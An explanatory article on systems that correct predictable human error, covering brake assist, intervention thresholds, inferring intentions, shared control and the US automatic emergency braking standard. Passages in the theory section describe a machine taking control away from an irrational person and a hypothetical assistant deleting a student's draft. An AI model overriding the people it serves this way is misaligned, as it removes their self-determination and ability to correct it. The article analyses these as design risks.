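# Designing AI systems that compensate for predictable human error

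## Predictable human error and the systems that correct it

People make some errors so regularly that designers can plan for them. Drivers brake too gently in an emergency, office workers send emails without the promised attachment, and doctors prescribe antibiotics for infections that antibiotics cannot cure. Designers can predict that such errors will happen, but not who will make the next one. A correcting system is a machine that warns of such an error, blocks it, changes it or repairs its effect. Cars have had correcting systems for decades, and one of the simplest is brake assist.

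### Brake assist

In 1992 Mercedes-Benz tested drivers in a simulator and found that in an emergency most of them hit the brake pedal quickly but often not hard enough. Breitling and Breuer, both members of the company's staff, write in *E-Safety* that this finding led to the invention of brake assist, which went into series production in 1996 and became standard on all Mercedes-Benz passenger cars in 1997. They give no sample size for the 1992 tests. According to a German-language press report of September 1994, in the Zwischengas archive, 90 per cent of drivers in the company's Berlin simulator either pressed the pedal too timidly or braked fully only when it was too late. Dodd and Knight (2007), in *Technical Assistance and Economic Analysis in the Field of Legislation*, a study by the British research firm TRL for the European Commission, write that TRL and many other organisations had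 found the same weakness in real drivers.

An ordinary brake servo multiplies the force of the driver's foot by about the same factor however fast the foot moves. Brake assist also measures pedal speed. Above a set speed, an extra valve applies the servo's full force within a fraction of a second, then disengages when the driver eases off. The design rests on an error model, meaning a set of assumptions about which errors people make, when they make them, and how these errors appear in the data the machine receives. The model for brake assist assumes only that a driver who presses the pedal fast wants to stop as hard as the car can.

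Breitling and Breuer put the gain at up to 45 per cent of the braking distance from 100 km/h on a dry road. According to the 1994 report, however, timid braking *lengthened* the distance by up to 45 per cent, and undoing that would shorten it by only about 31 per cent (1 − 1/1.45). One of the two accounts has probably confused the increase with the reduction.

The company ran a second simulator study to test whether the device prevents collisions. Each of the 55 participants drove through a village at 50 km/h until a child ran into the road, and only an emergency stop could avoid hitting the child. The share of drivers who had the accident was 26 percentage points lower with brake assist. German accident records provide weaker evidence of the same effect. Rear-end collisions caused by Mercedes-Benz cars fell from 10.5 to 9.7 per 10,000 newly registered cars after brake assist became standard,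 while the rate for other makes hardly changed. This before-and-after comparison comes from the manufacturer, and it cannot separate the effect of brake assist from that of any other improvements to its cars in the same years.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The usual vocabulary for human error comes from the psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason. In a slip, the person has the right plan but carries it out wrongly, as when a driver means to brake but presses the accelerator, or an office worker means to answer one colleague but clicks "reply all". In a lapse, the person forgets a step, such as turning on the headlights at dusk or attaching a file to an email. A mistake, in the narrower sense used here, is an action that goes as planned when the plan is bad, as when a driver wrongly judges a gap in oncoming traffic to be wide enough, or an accountant applies last year's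 tax rate, believing it still holds. In a violation, the person deliberately breaks a rule, for example by speeding to make an appointment or lending out a password because a new account takes a week.

Classifications of human error differ on where lapses belong. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) groups them with mistakes, as failures of planning. Reason's scheme groups them with slips, which seems more useful for a designer. Someone who has forgotten a step will usually welcome a reminder, whereas someone acting on a false belief won't see the need for one, and a speeding driver already knows the limit. Weak emergency braking is closest to a slip. The driver has the right plan but doesn't brake hard enough, so a machine can help simply by increasing the braking force.

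Any of these errors can be systematic or random. Systematic errors go in the same direction under the same conditions, while random errors follow no pattern that anyone could state beforehand. Emergency braking involves both kinds, since drivers vary in how hard they press, but most press less hard than the brakes allow. A designer can provide the missing force in advance because the error is nearly always in the same direction. Random variation can't be corrected specifically, so the designer can only add general tolerance, such as a wide verge, an airbag or an undo key. The National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024), a handbook for American road-safety engineers, calls for this tolerance across the whole transport system and adds that engineers cannot provide it without an accurate understanding of why people make errors.

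Single errors are unpredictable, but some classes of error can be predicted, as brake assist shows. It is therefore too strong to say, as Reason does in the view Xiao and colleagues report, that the errors of the person at the controls are unpredictable and that only the latent conditions around that person, such as a confusing layout or a bad procedure, can be found in advance.

### Forms of correction

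A correction can take at least six forms. The table orders them by how much the machine does at the moment of the error, from least to most. Authority means the right to decide the outcome when the person and the system disagree.

| Form | Example | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign the task so that the error cannot occur | A diesel nozzle too wide for a petrol car's filler neck | The designer, in advance |
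| Warn | Grooves in a road's edge line that shake a drifting car | The person |
| Ask for confirmation | A mail program that asks about a missing attachment before it sends | The person, who has to decide twice |
| Amplify the person's action | Brake assist | The person over starting and stopping, the machine over strength |
| Block the action | A gear selector that stays in Park until the driver presses the brake | The machine, unless the designer provides an override |
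| Act in the person's place | A car that brakes by itself | The machine, until the person takes over (if the design allows it) |

A person overrides an intervention by cancelling or ignoring it. Redesign is at the weak end of the table because nothing intervenes when the person acts, but it is also the hardest to override. For example, a driver can ignore a shaking steering wheel but would struggle to fit the wide nozzle into the narrow pipe.

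A warning can work without identifying the cause of the error. Shinar (2019), in *Crash causation countermeasures and policy*, gives grooved edge lines as a countermeasure to both fatigue and distraction, and the grooves work the same way for both because the wheel crosses the line in either case. Systems that amplify the driver's action, such as brake assist, work only if the driver acts. Stämpfle and Branz, in *Longitudinal Collision Avoidance*, report that the driver does not brake at all in nearly 50 per cent of collisions, where brake assist cannot help, and brakes too weakly in a further 20 per cent.

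That gap is the reason for putting several forms into one car. Breitling and Breuer describe a later Mercedes-Benz system with radar that goes through three of them in about two seconds:

- About 2.6 seconds before the computed impact, the car sounds a warning.
- If the driver presses the pedal firmly, a successor to brake assist works out the force needed to avoid the car ahead and supplies that much and no more, out of regard for the traffic behind.
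- If the driver has still done nothing at about 1.6 seconds, the car brakes partially on its own. This is an early form of automatic emergency braking (AEB), in which the car brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has braked too little or not at all. The driver then has about one second left in which to swerve or brake fully.

The company tested this on 70 drivers in a simulator. They followed a column of cars at about 80 km/h, and a crash scene on the left of the road drew their eyes just as the car in front braked hard. The warnings prompted 53 per cent to react in time to avoid a collision. Another 17 per cent avoided one after reacting only when their own car began to brake. The remaining 30 per cent crashed, at an average of 35 km/h instead of 45. The 45 is presumably a calculation, as Breitling and Breuer mention no comparison group for this test. The automatic braking therefore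 helped drivers who had not responded to the warnings, though for most of them it only made the crash less severe.

Authority over the car during automatic braking is less settled than the table suggests. DEKRA's *Full braking*, advice from a German vehicle-inspection company, warns that many emergency braking systems switch off once the driver starts to steer, accelerate or brake, and sometimes when the driver merely uses the indicator. Designers who hand authority back at the first sign of a reaction are assuming that the driver is reacting well. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that led to brake assist, that drivers do react, but too weakly.

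### Four outcomes

An intervention is any act of the correcting system that the person notices or that changes the outcome, from a warning to full control. The person either is or is not making the error, and the system either intervenes or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Brake assist makes a correct intervention when a driver in danger presses the pedal fast but weakly and the system applies full braking. It makes a false intervention when a driver presses briskly for an amber light and the system applies full braking with a lorry close behind. It misses an intervention when the danger is real and the press is weak, but the pedal moves too slowly to trigger the system. The fourth outcome, correct silence, occurs at nearly every ordinary stop, when the driver makes no error and the system does not intervene.

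Dodd and Knight point out that a manufacturer could set the pedal speed that triggers brake assist so low that the system often comes on by mistake, or so high that it never comes on. Among the systems manufacturers described to TRL, those that respond to pedal speed alone had triggers from 90 to 620 millimetres per second, although the makers may not all have measured at the same point on the pedal. Some of this variation is justified. The European manufacturers' association told TRL that the feel of a pedal changes how people press it, so the speed that marks an emergency in one car may be ordinary braking in another. Other systems combine several measurements. In one of these, the required pedal speed rises steeply when the car is moving very slowly, so that the system stays off when the driver does not want it. To measure false interventions before choosing a trigger, Hirose, Taniguchi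 and colleagues (2008), in *A Study on the Effect of Brake Assist Systems (BAS)*, varied the trigger's timing in a simulator and counted how often brake assist came on in normal braking. The best setting depends on the base rate, which is the share of all occasions on which people make the error, and on how serious each kind of failure is.

Missed interventions were the larger problem in the most careful test of brake assist on ordinary drivers. In *Human Performance Evaluation of Light Vehicle Brake Assist Systems*, Fitch, Blanco and colleagues (2010) had 64 people drive a Mercedes-Benz or a Volvo at 45 mph (72 km/h) on a closed track, where an inflatable barricade unexpectedly rose across the road. Eleven drivers stopped. Four of them braked hard enough to activate the anti-lock brakes, but none triggered brake assist. When drivers knew the barricade was coming, three triggered it. After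 the experimenters showed them how to stamp on the pedal, 18 of the 64 (28 per cent) did.

Tests of the same Mercedes-Benz with a mechanical pedal-pusher help explain this. When the device pressed about hard enough to trigger brake assist, the system shortened the stop by 20.2 feet (about 6 metres). When it pressed as hard as it could, the gain was 0.1 feet. Brake assist therefore helps drivers who press fast enough to trigger it but too weakly to stop well without it. It doesn't help drivers who press both slowly and softly, and they may well need help most. The error model correctly assumed that drivers press too softly, but the drivers at the barricade also pressed more slowly than it assumed.

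This is hard to reconcile with the gain of 26 percentage points in the company's simulator. An inflatable barricade may frighten people less than a child in the road, and the trigger for brake assist differs between cars. Still, the American track test, which Fitch and colleagues ran for the US road-safety agency and not for a manufacturer, is the better evidence of how seldom untrained drivers trigger brake assist. It is much weaker evidence of how far brake assist shortens a stop once it is on. Stops were an average of 1.43 feet shorter among the 13 drivers whom the researchers could compare with and without it, and with so few people that difference is indistinguishable from zero.

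### The "90 per cent" figure

Arguments for systems that correct human error often begin with the claim that such error causes 90 per cent of crashes. Smith (2013), in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, collected the sources for this claim and judged a 1979 American study the most thorough. The best-known later figure, 94 per cent, comes from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015), a fact sheet from the US road-safety agency on 5,470 crashes. Investigators normally gave each crash one "critical reason", often the last failure in the chain of events, and assigned it to the driver in 94 per cent of cases. The fact sheet warns against reading the critical reason as the cause of the crash. Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) reports that Elaine Chao, then US transportation secretary, told a television channel in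 2018 that 94 per cent of accidents occur because of human error.

A crash usually requires several conditions at once, and even when a driver's error came last, the crash might still have happened without it. Removing the driver does not eliminate error either, because whatever replaces the driver can also fail.

In *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), IIHS, an American insurers' research institute, accepted that driver mistakes play a role in virtually all crashes, but estimated that self-driving cars might prevent only about a third of them if they drove too much like people. Conversely, a system that corrects weak braking can prevent a crash without addressing its critical reason, since a driver who brakes too weakly is often responding to a danger that somebody else created.

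The breakdown of the 94 per cent is more useful to a designer than the total. Of the crashes with a driver-related critical reason, NHTSA attributed 41 per cent to recognition errors, such as inattention, 33 per cent to decision errors, such as driving too fast for the conditions, and 11 per cent to performance errors, such as poor steering control. A driver who has not seen a hazard will not brake for it, so systems that correct recognition errors, the largest group, mostly have to warn the driver or act in the driver's place.

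## Theory: when to intervene, and how to tell an error from an intention

A correcting system can only estimate from its data the probability that a person is making a mistake, so the designer has to decide how high that probability must be before the system intervenes. Decision theory gives a short rule for setting this threshold. The rule is easy to apply when nobody could want the outcome, as when a car is about to hit a wall, but much harder when the system must also guess what the person is trying to do.

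### The intervention threshold

Let p be the probability that the person is making a mistake, given everything the system can observe. Let B be the benefit of correcting a real mistake and C the cost of a false intervention, both compared with doing nothing. An intervention gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so on average it does more good than harm when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (B + C).

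If B = 20 and C = 1, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent, so the system should intervene even when there is a 95 per cent chance that the person is right. For example, a mail program that wrongly asks about a missing attachment delays the sender by a second or two, while a correct question saves them a second email and some embarrassment.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent, and if a false intervention does five times as much harm as a correct one prevents, it is 83 per cent. B is only the harm that the intervention prevents, which can be much less than the harm of the mistake. Automatic braking may only make a crash less severe, and a warning that comes too late for the driver to react prevents no harm.

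### Base rates

A good detector can still produce mostly false alarms if the error is rare. Suppose a system checks 10,000 decisions, of which 2 per cent are wrong. If it detects 90 per cent of the errors and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the correct decisions, it will flag 180 errors and 490 correct decisions.

| | System raises an alert | System raises no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Decision is wrong (200) | 180, each worth +20 | 20, each worth 0 |
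| Decision is right (9,800) | 490, each worth −1 | 9,310, each worth 0 |

The system has a net value of 180 × 20 − 490 = 3,110, even though 490 of its 670 alerts (73 per cent) are wrong and most users would call it a bad system. The alerts also meet the threshold, since 27 per cent are right and only 4.8 per cent need to be.

The calculation so far holds only if people act on every true alert. If they act on only a share h of them, the value is 3,600h − 490, which is negative when h is below about 14 per cent. The share could fall that low because people who see nearly three wrong alerts for every right one may stop reading them, an effect that experimenters have measured.

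Setting C at 1 also assumes that a person who gets a false alert checks the decision and keeps it. Someone who instead drops a correct decision because of the alert has made a new mistake, which presumably means a loss of about 20. If people do this with more than about 32 per cent of the false alerts (3,110 / (490 × 20)), the whole gain disappears, even if they heed every true alert. This tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it is called automation bias. The system therefore helps only if people check its alerts rather than ignoring them or following them automatically.

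The result is just as sensitive to the base rate of errors. If only 0.2 per cent of the decisions are wrong, the same detector raises 18 true alerts and 499 false ones, for a net value of −139. It breaks even at a base rate of about 0.28 per cent. A detector that helps a careless user can therefore hinder a careful one, and if people learn from its corrections, it becomes less useful as they improve.

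### The cost to the driver

B and C are hard to measure, especially when C is mostly annoyance. Goodrich and Boer (2000), in *Designing Human-Centered Automation*, tried to measure both for a system that stops cars from drifting out of their lane. They did much of the work at a Nissan research laboratory. Their main principle is that the machine may act only if the likely gain in safety outweighs the likely loss of driver autonomy. They add a principle of domination, which rules out any action if another is better for safety or autonomy and no worse for the other.

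They also include a weight, b, for how much a particular driver minds interference. In the notation above, the threshold becomes bC / (B + bC), so for a driver who minds false alarms twice as much as average, it rises from 4.8 to 9.1 per cent.

Benefit and cost both depend on the time to lane crossing, which is how long the car would take to leave its lane if the driver held the wheel still. An early warning gives the driver plenty of time, but it is less likely to prompt a correction because it has little to do with what the car is doing at that moment. The expected benefit therefore rises and then falls as the time to lane crossing increases. Using figures from earlier studies, Goodrich and Boer put the peak at 4 seconds for a warning and 2 seconds for automatic steering. The cost rises steeply with the time to lane crossing, since early interventions are more frequent, less helpful and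 more often false. Benefit exceeds cost below 2.03 seconds for a warning and below 1.01 seconds for automatic steering. At long times to lane crossing, a warning is both safer and less intrusive than automatic steering, so domination excludes automatic steering.

A second set of figures, from a computer model of a skilled driver, gave much later thresholds. At one setting of b, the system warns at 0.76 seconds and steers at 0.61 seconds, with a 6.9 per cent chance of falsely warning an attentive driver and a 3.7 per cent chance of falsely steering. Goodrich and Boer admit these rates look high, but say they should be judged against how often a real driver comes that close to the line.

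The late warnings seem a bigger problem. The authors cite figures showing that most drivers take between 1.5 and 4 seconds to respond to something unexpected, and 2.5 on average. A warning 0.76 seconds before the car reaches the line would come too late to keep most of them in the lane. The benefit curve still shows a gain at that point because it rises immediately from zero, with no minimum reaction time. No driver tried the system, and the authors set the cost of automatic steering relative to a warning partly by their own judgement. Their method of comparing safety with autonomy is therefore more useful to a designer than the thresholds it produced.

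### Soft and hard protection

The harm from a false intervention also depends on whether the person can cancel it. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a researcher on human-machine systems, distinguishes soft protection, which the person can overpower, from hard protection, which the person cannot. If a driver starts to change lanes towards a car in the blind spot, soft protection stiffens the steering wheel but still lets the driver turn it. Hard protection keeps the car in its lane whatever the driver does with the wheel.

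Soft protection does less harm when the system is wrong, but it also prevents fewer errors, because a driver who is wrongly sure that the next lane is empty may push harder. If the checking system above blocked decisions outright, and a false block did 10 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 10/30, or 33 per cent. Only 27 per cent of the system's alerts are right. That is accurate enough for warnings, but blocking would turn the gain of 3,110 into a loss of 1,300.

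A designer can let the division of authority between human and system change with the circumstances, which Goodrich and Boer, citing Inagaki, call "situation-adaptive autonomy". For example, drivers accept being closer to the edge of the lane on a series of sharp bends than on a straight road, and the system could tolerate this too. Goodrich and Boer leave open how and when a system should adapt.

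### The identification problem

The threshold assumes that the system knows what would count as a mistake. But an action is a mistake only in relation to what the person wants, and the system observes only the action. Suppose a car drifts over the edge line of a motorway with its indicator off. At least two explanations fit:

- The driver wants to stay in the lane and has stopped paying attention.
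- The driver wants to stop on the hard shoulder and has forgotten to indicate.

Steering the car back helps the inattentive driver and obstructs the one who is trying to stop, perhaps because of smoke from the engine.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this ambiguity applies to any behaviour. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a value to every action in every situation, and so represents what the person wants. The planner turns those wants into behaviour, and so contains all of the person's biases and limitations. A machine observes only the behaviour, which is compatible with any reward function because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward. Watching the person for longer does not help, because the proof holds even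 if the machine can predict perfectly what the person would do in every situation.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit the same data, does not reliably show what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation, and they find that absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. In another, every action was exactly what the person wanted, so nobody ever makes a mistake. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of almost the same length, in which the person wants the exact opposite and always does whatever is worst for getting it.

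A sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones because it has to include many particular facts about human bias. In one cited experiment, irrelevant digits changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people would have to give the size of each effect. This part of the argument is conjecture, but it seems plausible.

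The result applies to a machine that starts with no assumptions about what people want, but a designer can supply some. The designers of automatic emergency braking assume that drivers do not want to hit the car in front, and they are nearly always right. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative and show that no machine can derive it from behaviour alone. They argue that people must share many such assumptions, since people often agree about each other's goals and errors.

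Assumptions about what the user intends become less reliable as the task gets broader. Drivers cross lane markings on purpose every day, so a lane-keeping system needs some further sign of intention, such as the indicator, and that sign is missing when a driver changes lanes on purpose but forgets to signal. A system that corrects someone's spending has even less evidence of intention, because an extravagant purchase may be an impulse or a present.

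### Assumptions and data that help

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Any human observer would conclude that the student underestimated the work, but a machine that treats all human error as random noise has no reason to prefer that explanation. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse. If the machine assumes that the student overvalues short-term pleasure, it may infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night and, trying to help, might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

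The researchers asked which extra assumptions would let a machine learn a person's biases from data. They first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This is not enough, because the person could still want the opposite of what they seem to want and always fail to get it. They therefore also assumed either that the person is fairly good at the tasks or that the machine is given the person's goal in some of them.

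If the person's goals are known for some tasks, the machine first learns an error model from those tasks. It then keeps that model fixed and, in each new task, looks for the goal that best explains what the person did. A car maker could do something similar by telling test drivers where to go, recording their errors, and using that record to interpret the actions of drivers whose destinations are unknown.

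Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people who moved around a grid with built-in biases such as overconfidence or short-sightedness. Learning the bias gave better estimates of the goal than assuming the wrong bias. But to learn it, they had to replace an exact model of planning with a neural network, and the network's inaccuracies outweighed the benefit of learning. They conclude that, at least for the foreseeable future, machines need both data and what researchers already know about human biases.

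That supports the way engineers designed brake assist, specifying an error model by hand after watching drivers. Real people are likely harder to learn from than the simulated ones because, as Shah and colleagues point out, a person probably has different biases in different tasks.

Knowing what information the person used can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a full house that only four tens can beat. Bob is betting very confidently, and Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and has judged from his confidence that he has the tens. The call fits both goals, though they are opposites. If the machine could detect whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, it could infer her goal. An eye-tracking camera might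 provide similar evidence for the car at the edge line, because a driver who has just looked at the hard shoulder probably means to use it.

A bias can make a person's goals easier to infer, provided the machine models the bias correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person can try for either of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the choice doesn't show which one the person prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which does show the preference.

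### Shared control

In shared control, a person and a machine steer the same thing at the same time. The machine can help without knowing what the person wants, as long as its actions stay close to the person's. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes such a system for a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. Only the player, not the system, can see the flags. At each moment there are six possible actions: steer left, steer right or neither, each with the main engine on or off.

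1. It reads the position and motion of the spacecraft and the keys that the player is pressing.
2. It estimates the value of each of the six actions, meaning the total future reward it expects if the craft takes that action now. The keys count as evidence here, because they suggest where the player wants to land.
3. It subtracts the value of the worst action from all six, so that the worst action scores zero.
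4. It discards any action that scores less than (1 − α) times the best score. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the system's tolerance for poor decisions.
5. From the remaining actions, it carries out the one closest to the player's own, judged by whether the steering and the engine setting agree.

Suppose the best action scores 10 and the player steers left with the engine off, which scores 5. If α is 0.6, the cut-off is 4 and the system does what the player asked. If α is 0.3, the cut-off is 7 and the system has to choose something else. If steering left with the engine on scores 8, the system will normally choose that, keeping the player's steering and adding the missing thrust. The system always takes the best action when α is 0 and always follows the player when α is 1. α works much like the intervention threshold, except that it limits how bad the person's action can be, rather than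 how likely it is to be a mistake.

People control fast-moving things by watching what their own inputs do, so the system doesn't simply take the best action. Reddy and colleagues argue that if the machine keeps ignoring those inputs, they get worse, and they are its only evidence of where the player wants to go.

The system learned its values by trial and error. It lost points for speed and tilt, which are dangerous wherever the player wants to land, and gained or lost many more at the end of each flight depending on the result. The researchers strengthened the spacecraft's legs because the normal game was too hard for people. Twelve people then played 30 rounds with help and 30 without. All twelve landed successfully more often and crashed less often with help. Players with help landed between the flags more often than the system did alone, but they also crashed more often. Some players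 found the help inconsistent and thought it slowed the descent too much in order to keep the craft stable.

Reddy and colleagues also had four people land a real drone with its camera pointing at a chosen object, and again people did better with the system's help than alone. This is weaker evidence for correction than it seems, partly because only four people took part, but also because the system never changed a command. The researchers set α to 1 whenever the user pressed a key and to 0 otherwise, so the system flew the drone only when the user let go. Users typically turned the camera towards the object and then left the landing to the machine, which is a sensible division of labour but doesn't correct the user's mistakes.

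### When the assumed goal is wrong

The method's weak point is its estimate of value. If the system calculates value for the wrong goal, the user's correct actions score badly, and the system replaces them with actions that lead toward that goal. Lowering α makes this worse. The user will probably respond by pushing harder in the original direction, and a system that never revises its assumption about the goal will treat every push as another mistake.

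A system that revises its estimate of the goal after each input can recover if its error model is roughly right. In simulations, Reddy and colleagues gave the system a list of possible landing sites and a model of how a good pilot would fly to each, and the system inferred the probable site from the pilot's inputs. This helped a simulated pilot who reacted slowly but otherwise flew well a good deal, since such a pilot's inputs still resemble those of a good one.

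They also tested what happens when the error model is wrong. One simulated pilot never used the main engine and only fired a side thruster towards the landing site, so its inputs indicated the right direction but were not good flying. This pilot landed successfully in 46 of 100 flights with a system trained on it, but never with a system trained on the slow pilot. A third pilot, which flew well except that it sometimes pressed the wrong key, did about as well with the slow pilot's system (23 landings) as with its own (21). An error model can evidently help people who make different mistakes, as long as they mean the same thing by the same input.

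Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a person acts irrationally, even a machine that correctly understood that person's goals, and served only those, would do best by taking control away. They acknowledge that their mathematics has no term for self-determination, so nothing in it prevents this. The intervention threshold also omits self-determination, since it treats a correct intervention as pure gain even if the person resents it. Suppose being overruled harms the person by an amount A every time, whether or not the machine is right. A correct intervention then gains B − A and a false one loses C + A, so the threshold becomes (C + A) / (B + C). With B = 20, C = 1 and A = 3, it rises from 4.8 to 19 per cent. Goodrich and Boer include a similar penalty for lost autonomy, but they multiply it by the chance of a false alarm, so it applies mainly to interventions the driver did not need.

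### Predicting errors of judgement

A correcting system must also be right in the cases where the person is wrong. A second opinion that repeats the person's mistakes adds nothing, however accurate it is on average. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study this problem for someone who has their own forecast and an AI model's, but doesn't know how accurate the model is.

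They find a safe way to combine the two forecasts if the model's has at least some positive relation to the truth and its errors do not tend to go in the same direction as the person's. The person removes from the model's forecast everything that his or her own forecast already predicts, then adds a small part of what is left. If the errors do tend to go the same way, this is guaranteed to help only when

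γ < δ × v.

Here γ is the largest covariance the person considers possible between their own errors and the model's, δ is the smallest covariance they consider possible between the model's forecast and the truth, and v is the share of the variation in the person's own forecasts that is error. The more errors the person and the model have in common, the more accurate the model must be, or the less accurate the person, before the model is certain to help.

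Byun and Wilder derive a cautious form of the intervention threshold for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to invest in a project. The combined rule overrules a "no" only if even the most pessimistic estimate of the project's chances justifies the cost, and a "yes" only if even the most optimistic estimate does not. A designer who is unsure of p can apply the same caution. If p might be anywhere from 3 to 10 per cent and the threshold is 4.8 per cent, the system should let the person's decision stand.

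They then examined whether the errors of people and language models overlap in practice. They used 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and forecasts of the results of 43 social-science survey experiments. The models were GPT-5 for ForecastBench and GPT-5-mini for the surveys. The errors of people and models tended to go the same way in both, with a correlation of 0.963 on ForecastBench and 0.216 on the surveys (1 would mean they always rose and fell together).

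One remedy they tried was making the model correct for human error directly. They gave it a summary of the human forecasts and told it to estimate how far these were probably wrong, then adjust by double that amount in the opposite direction. On ForecastBench, this made the overlap worse, raising the correlation to 0.995, and made the model's own forecasts less accurate. On the surveys, the correlation fell slightly, to 0.175, and the model's forecasts became more accurate, but the combined forecast did not improve. Its mean squared error was 0.00520, compared with 0.00510 without the instruction and 0.00524 for recalibrated human forecasts alone.

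A cruder prompt, which asked for an unreasonable forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters, worked better. The correlation on the surveys fell to −0.338, the only negative value among the twelve combinations of prompt and task. The model's own forecasts were worse than before, yet the combined error fell to 0.00490, about 6 per cent below that of people alone. As the theory predicts, a less accurate model was more useful when combined with people, though the gain was small.

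The ForecastBench figures deserve less weight than the survey figures. The human forecasts have a mean squared error of 0.514, whereas answering "50 per cent" to every question would score 0.25 at worst. Either the forecasts were very bad or the scoring was faulty. Part of the very high correlation may also come from the way errors are calculated. If a person and a model both answer "60 per cent" to everything, both are too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors match perfectly even though neither has copied the other.

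Even so, the failure on the surveys is easy to understand. Drivers in an emergency nearly always brake too weakly, but a forecaster may be too high on one question and too low on the next. The prompt also gave the models no record of past human errors to learn from. Such a record might help, but perhaps only within a single subject. When Byun and Wilder fitted a method for combining human and model forecasts on some topics and applied it to another, the results varied widely by topic.

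## Written requirements for systems that correct people

The rule p > C / (B + C) cannot go straight into a regulation, because an inspector cannot measure the probability that a car's software assigned to a collision. Written requirements instead specify things an inspector can measure, such as the speeds at which a system must work and the crashes it must avoid on a test track. The choice of requirements also affects how many false interventions the public must accept in return for fewer missed ones. American carmakers and NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, have been arguing about this tradeoff since 2024.

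### The American braking standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks of up to 4,536 kg. Congress ordered such a rule in 2021, NHTSA issued it in May 2024, and most manufacturers must comply by September 2029. The opening summary of NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* identifies two driver errors that the rule addresses, not braking and braking too weakly. A complete system therefore has to warn the driver, brake if the driver does nothing, and add force if the driver presses the pedal too softly.

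In 2016, 20 manufacturers with more than 99 per cent of the American market promised to make low-speed AEB standard by September 2022, and about 90 per cent of the light vehicles built in 2022 had it. But the promise covered speeds only up to 40 km/h, and NHTSA says the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur above that. It also doubted that consumer safety ratings would spread pedestrian detection as fast as other equipment, since pedestrian detection protects people outside the car. Vehicles killed 6,272 pedestrians in the United States in 2019, and 77 per cent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. NHTSA expects its AEB rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year.

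The main requirements are as follows.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Warning | A sound and a visual signal before a collision, at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian |
| Braking | Automatic braking over the same speed ranges when a collision is imminent |
| Track tests | No contact with the test vehicle or the pedestrian dummy, at speeds of up to 100 km/h |
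| False activation | Two tests in which the car must not brake noticeably |
| Malfunction | A signal to the driver when the system detects a fault, or can no longer perform as required, even if the only cause is a dirty sensor |
| Switching off | No manual control whose sole purpose is to turn AEB off |

In one false-activation test, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover trenches in the road. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. Both situations are known to cause sensor errors, since a steel plate reflects radar strongly and a parked car can look like an obstacle in the lane. In each test, the system may add no more than 0.25 g of deceleration, roughly a quarter of what a full emergency stop produces.

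The tests also reflect both halves of the error model. NHTSA's 2023 proposal called for cars to avoid a collision at up to 80 km/h when nobody touches the brake, and at up to 100 km/h when a robot presses the pedal as a weak-braking driver might. The robot's press is itself a model of driver error. Volkswagen asked NHTSA to specify the press more fully, and NHTSA refused. The choice probably matters less here than it did for brake assist, because AEB can detect danger from the road ahead as well as from the pedal.

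### An outcome without a trigger

FMVSS 127 specifies what the braking must achieve, but not when it must start or how hard it must be. Carmakers petitioned NHTSA to define an "imminent" collision. In November 2024, NHTSA (2024) declined because the word has its plain meaning. It also deleted the word from the test requirement for vehicles ahead, to make clear that the test does not assess when the brakes are applied.

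The standard leaves manufacturers free to choose their sensors and improve their software without waiting for a new rule, but it contains no general criterion for braking too early. The tests stop at 100 km/h while the requirement to brake extends to 145 km/h, so braking too late is not tested between those speeds.

The requirements for automatic emergency braking (AEB) also leave partly open whether the driver or the system has the final say. They prohibit a switch just for turning AEB off, but allow the system to deactivate itself in certain situations. The four groups of requirements in NHTSA's summary don't address what happens if the driver steers or accelerates while the car is braking. DEKRA warned that many existing systems stop braking when this happens.

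### The dispute over contact

Toyota, Volkswagen and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers in the United States, petitioned NHTSA to relax the rule. They wanted the track tests to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. Petitioners also asked for lower top speeds and for a car to pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven.

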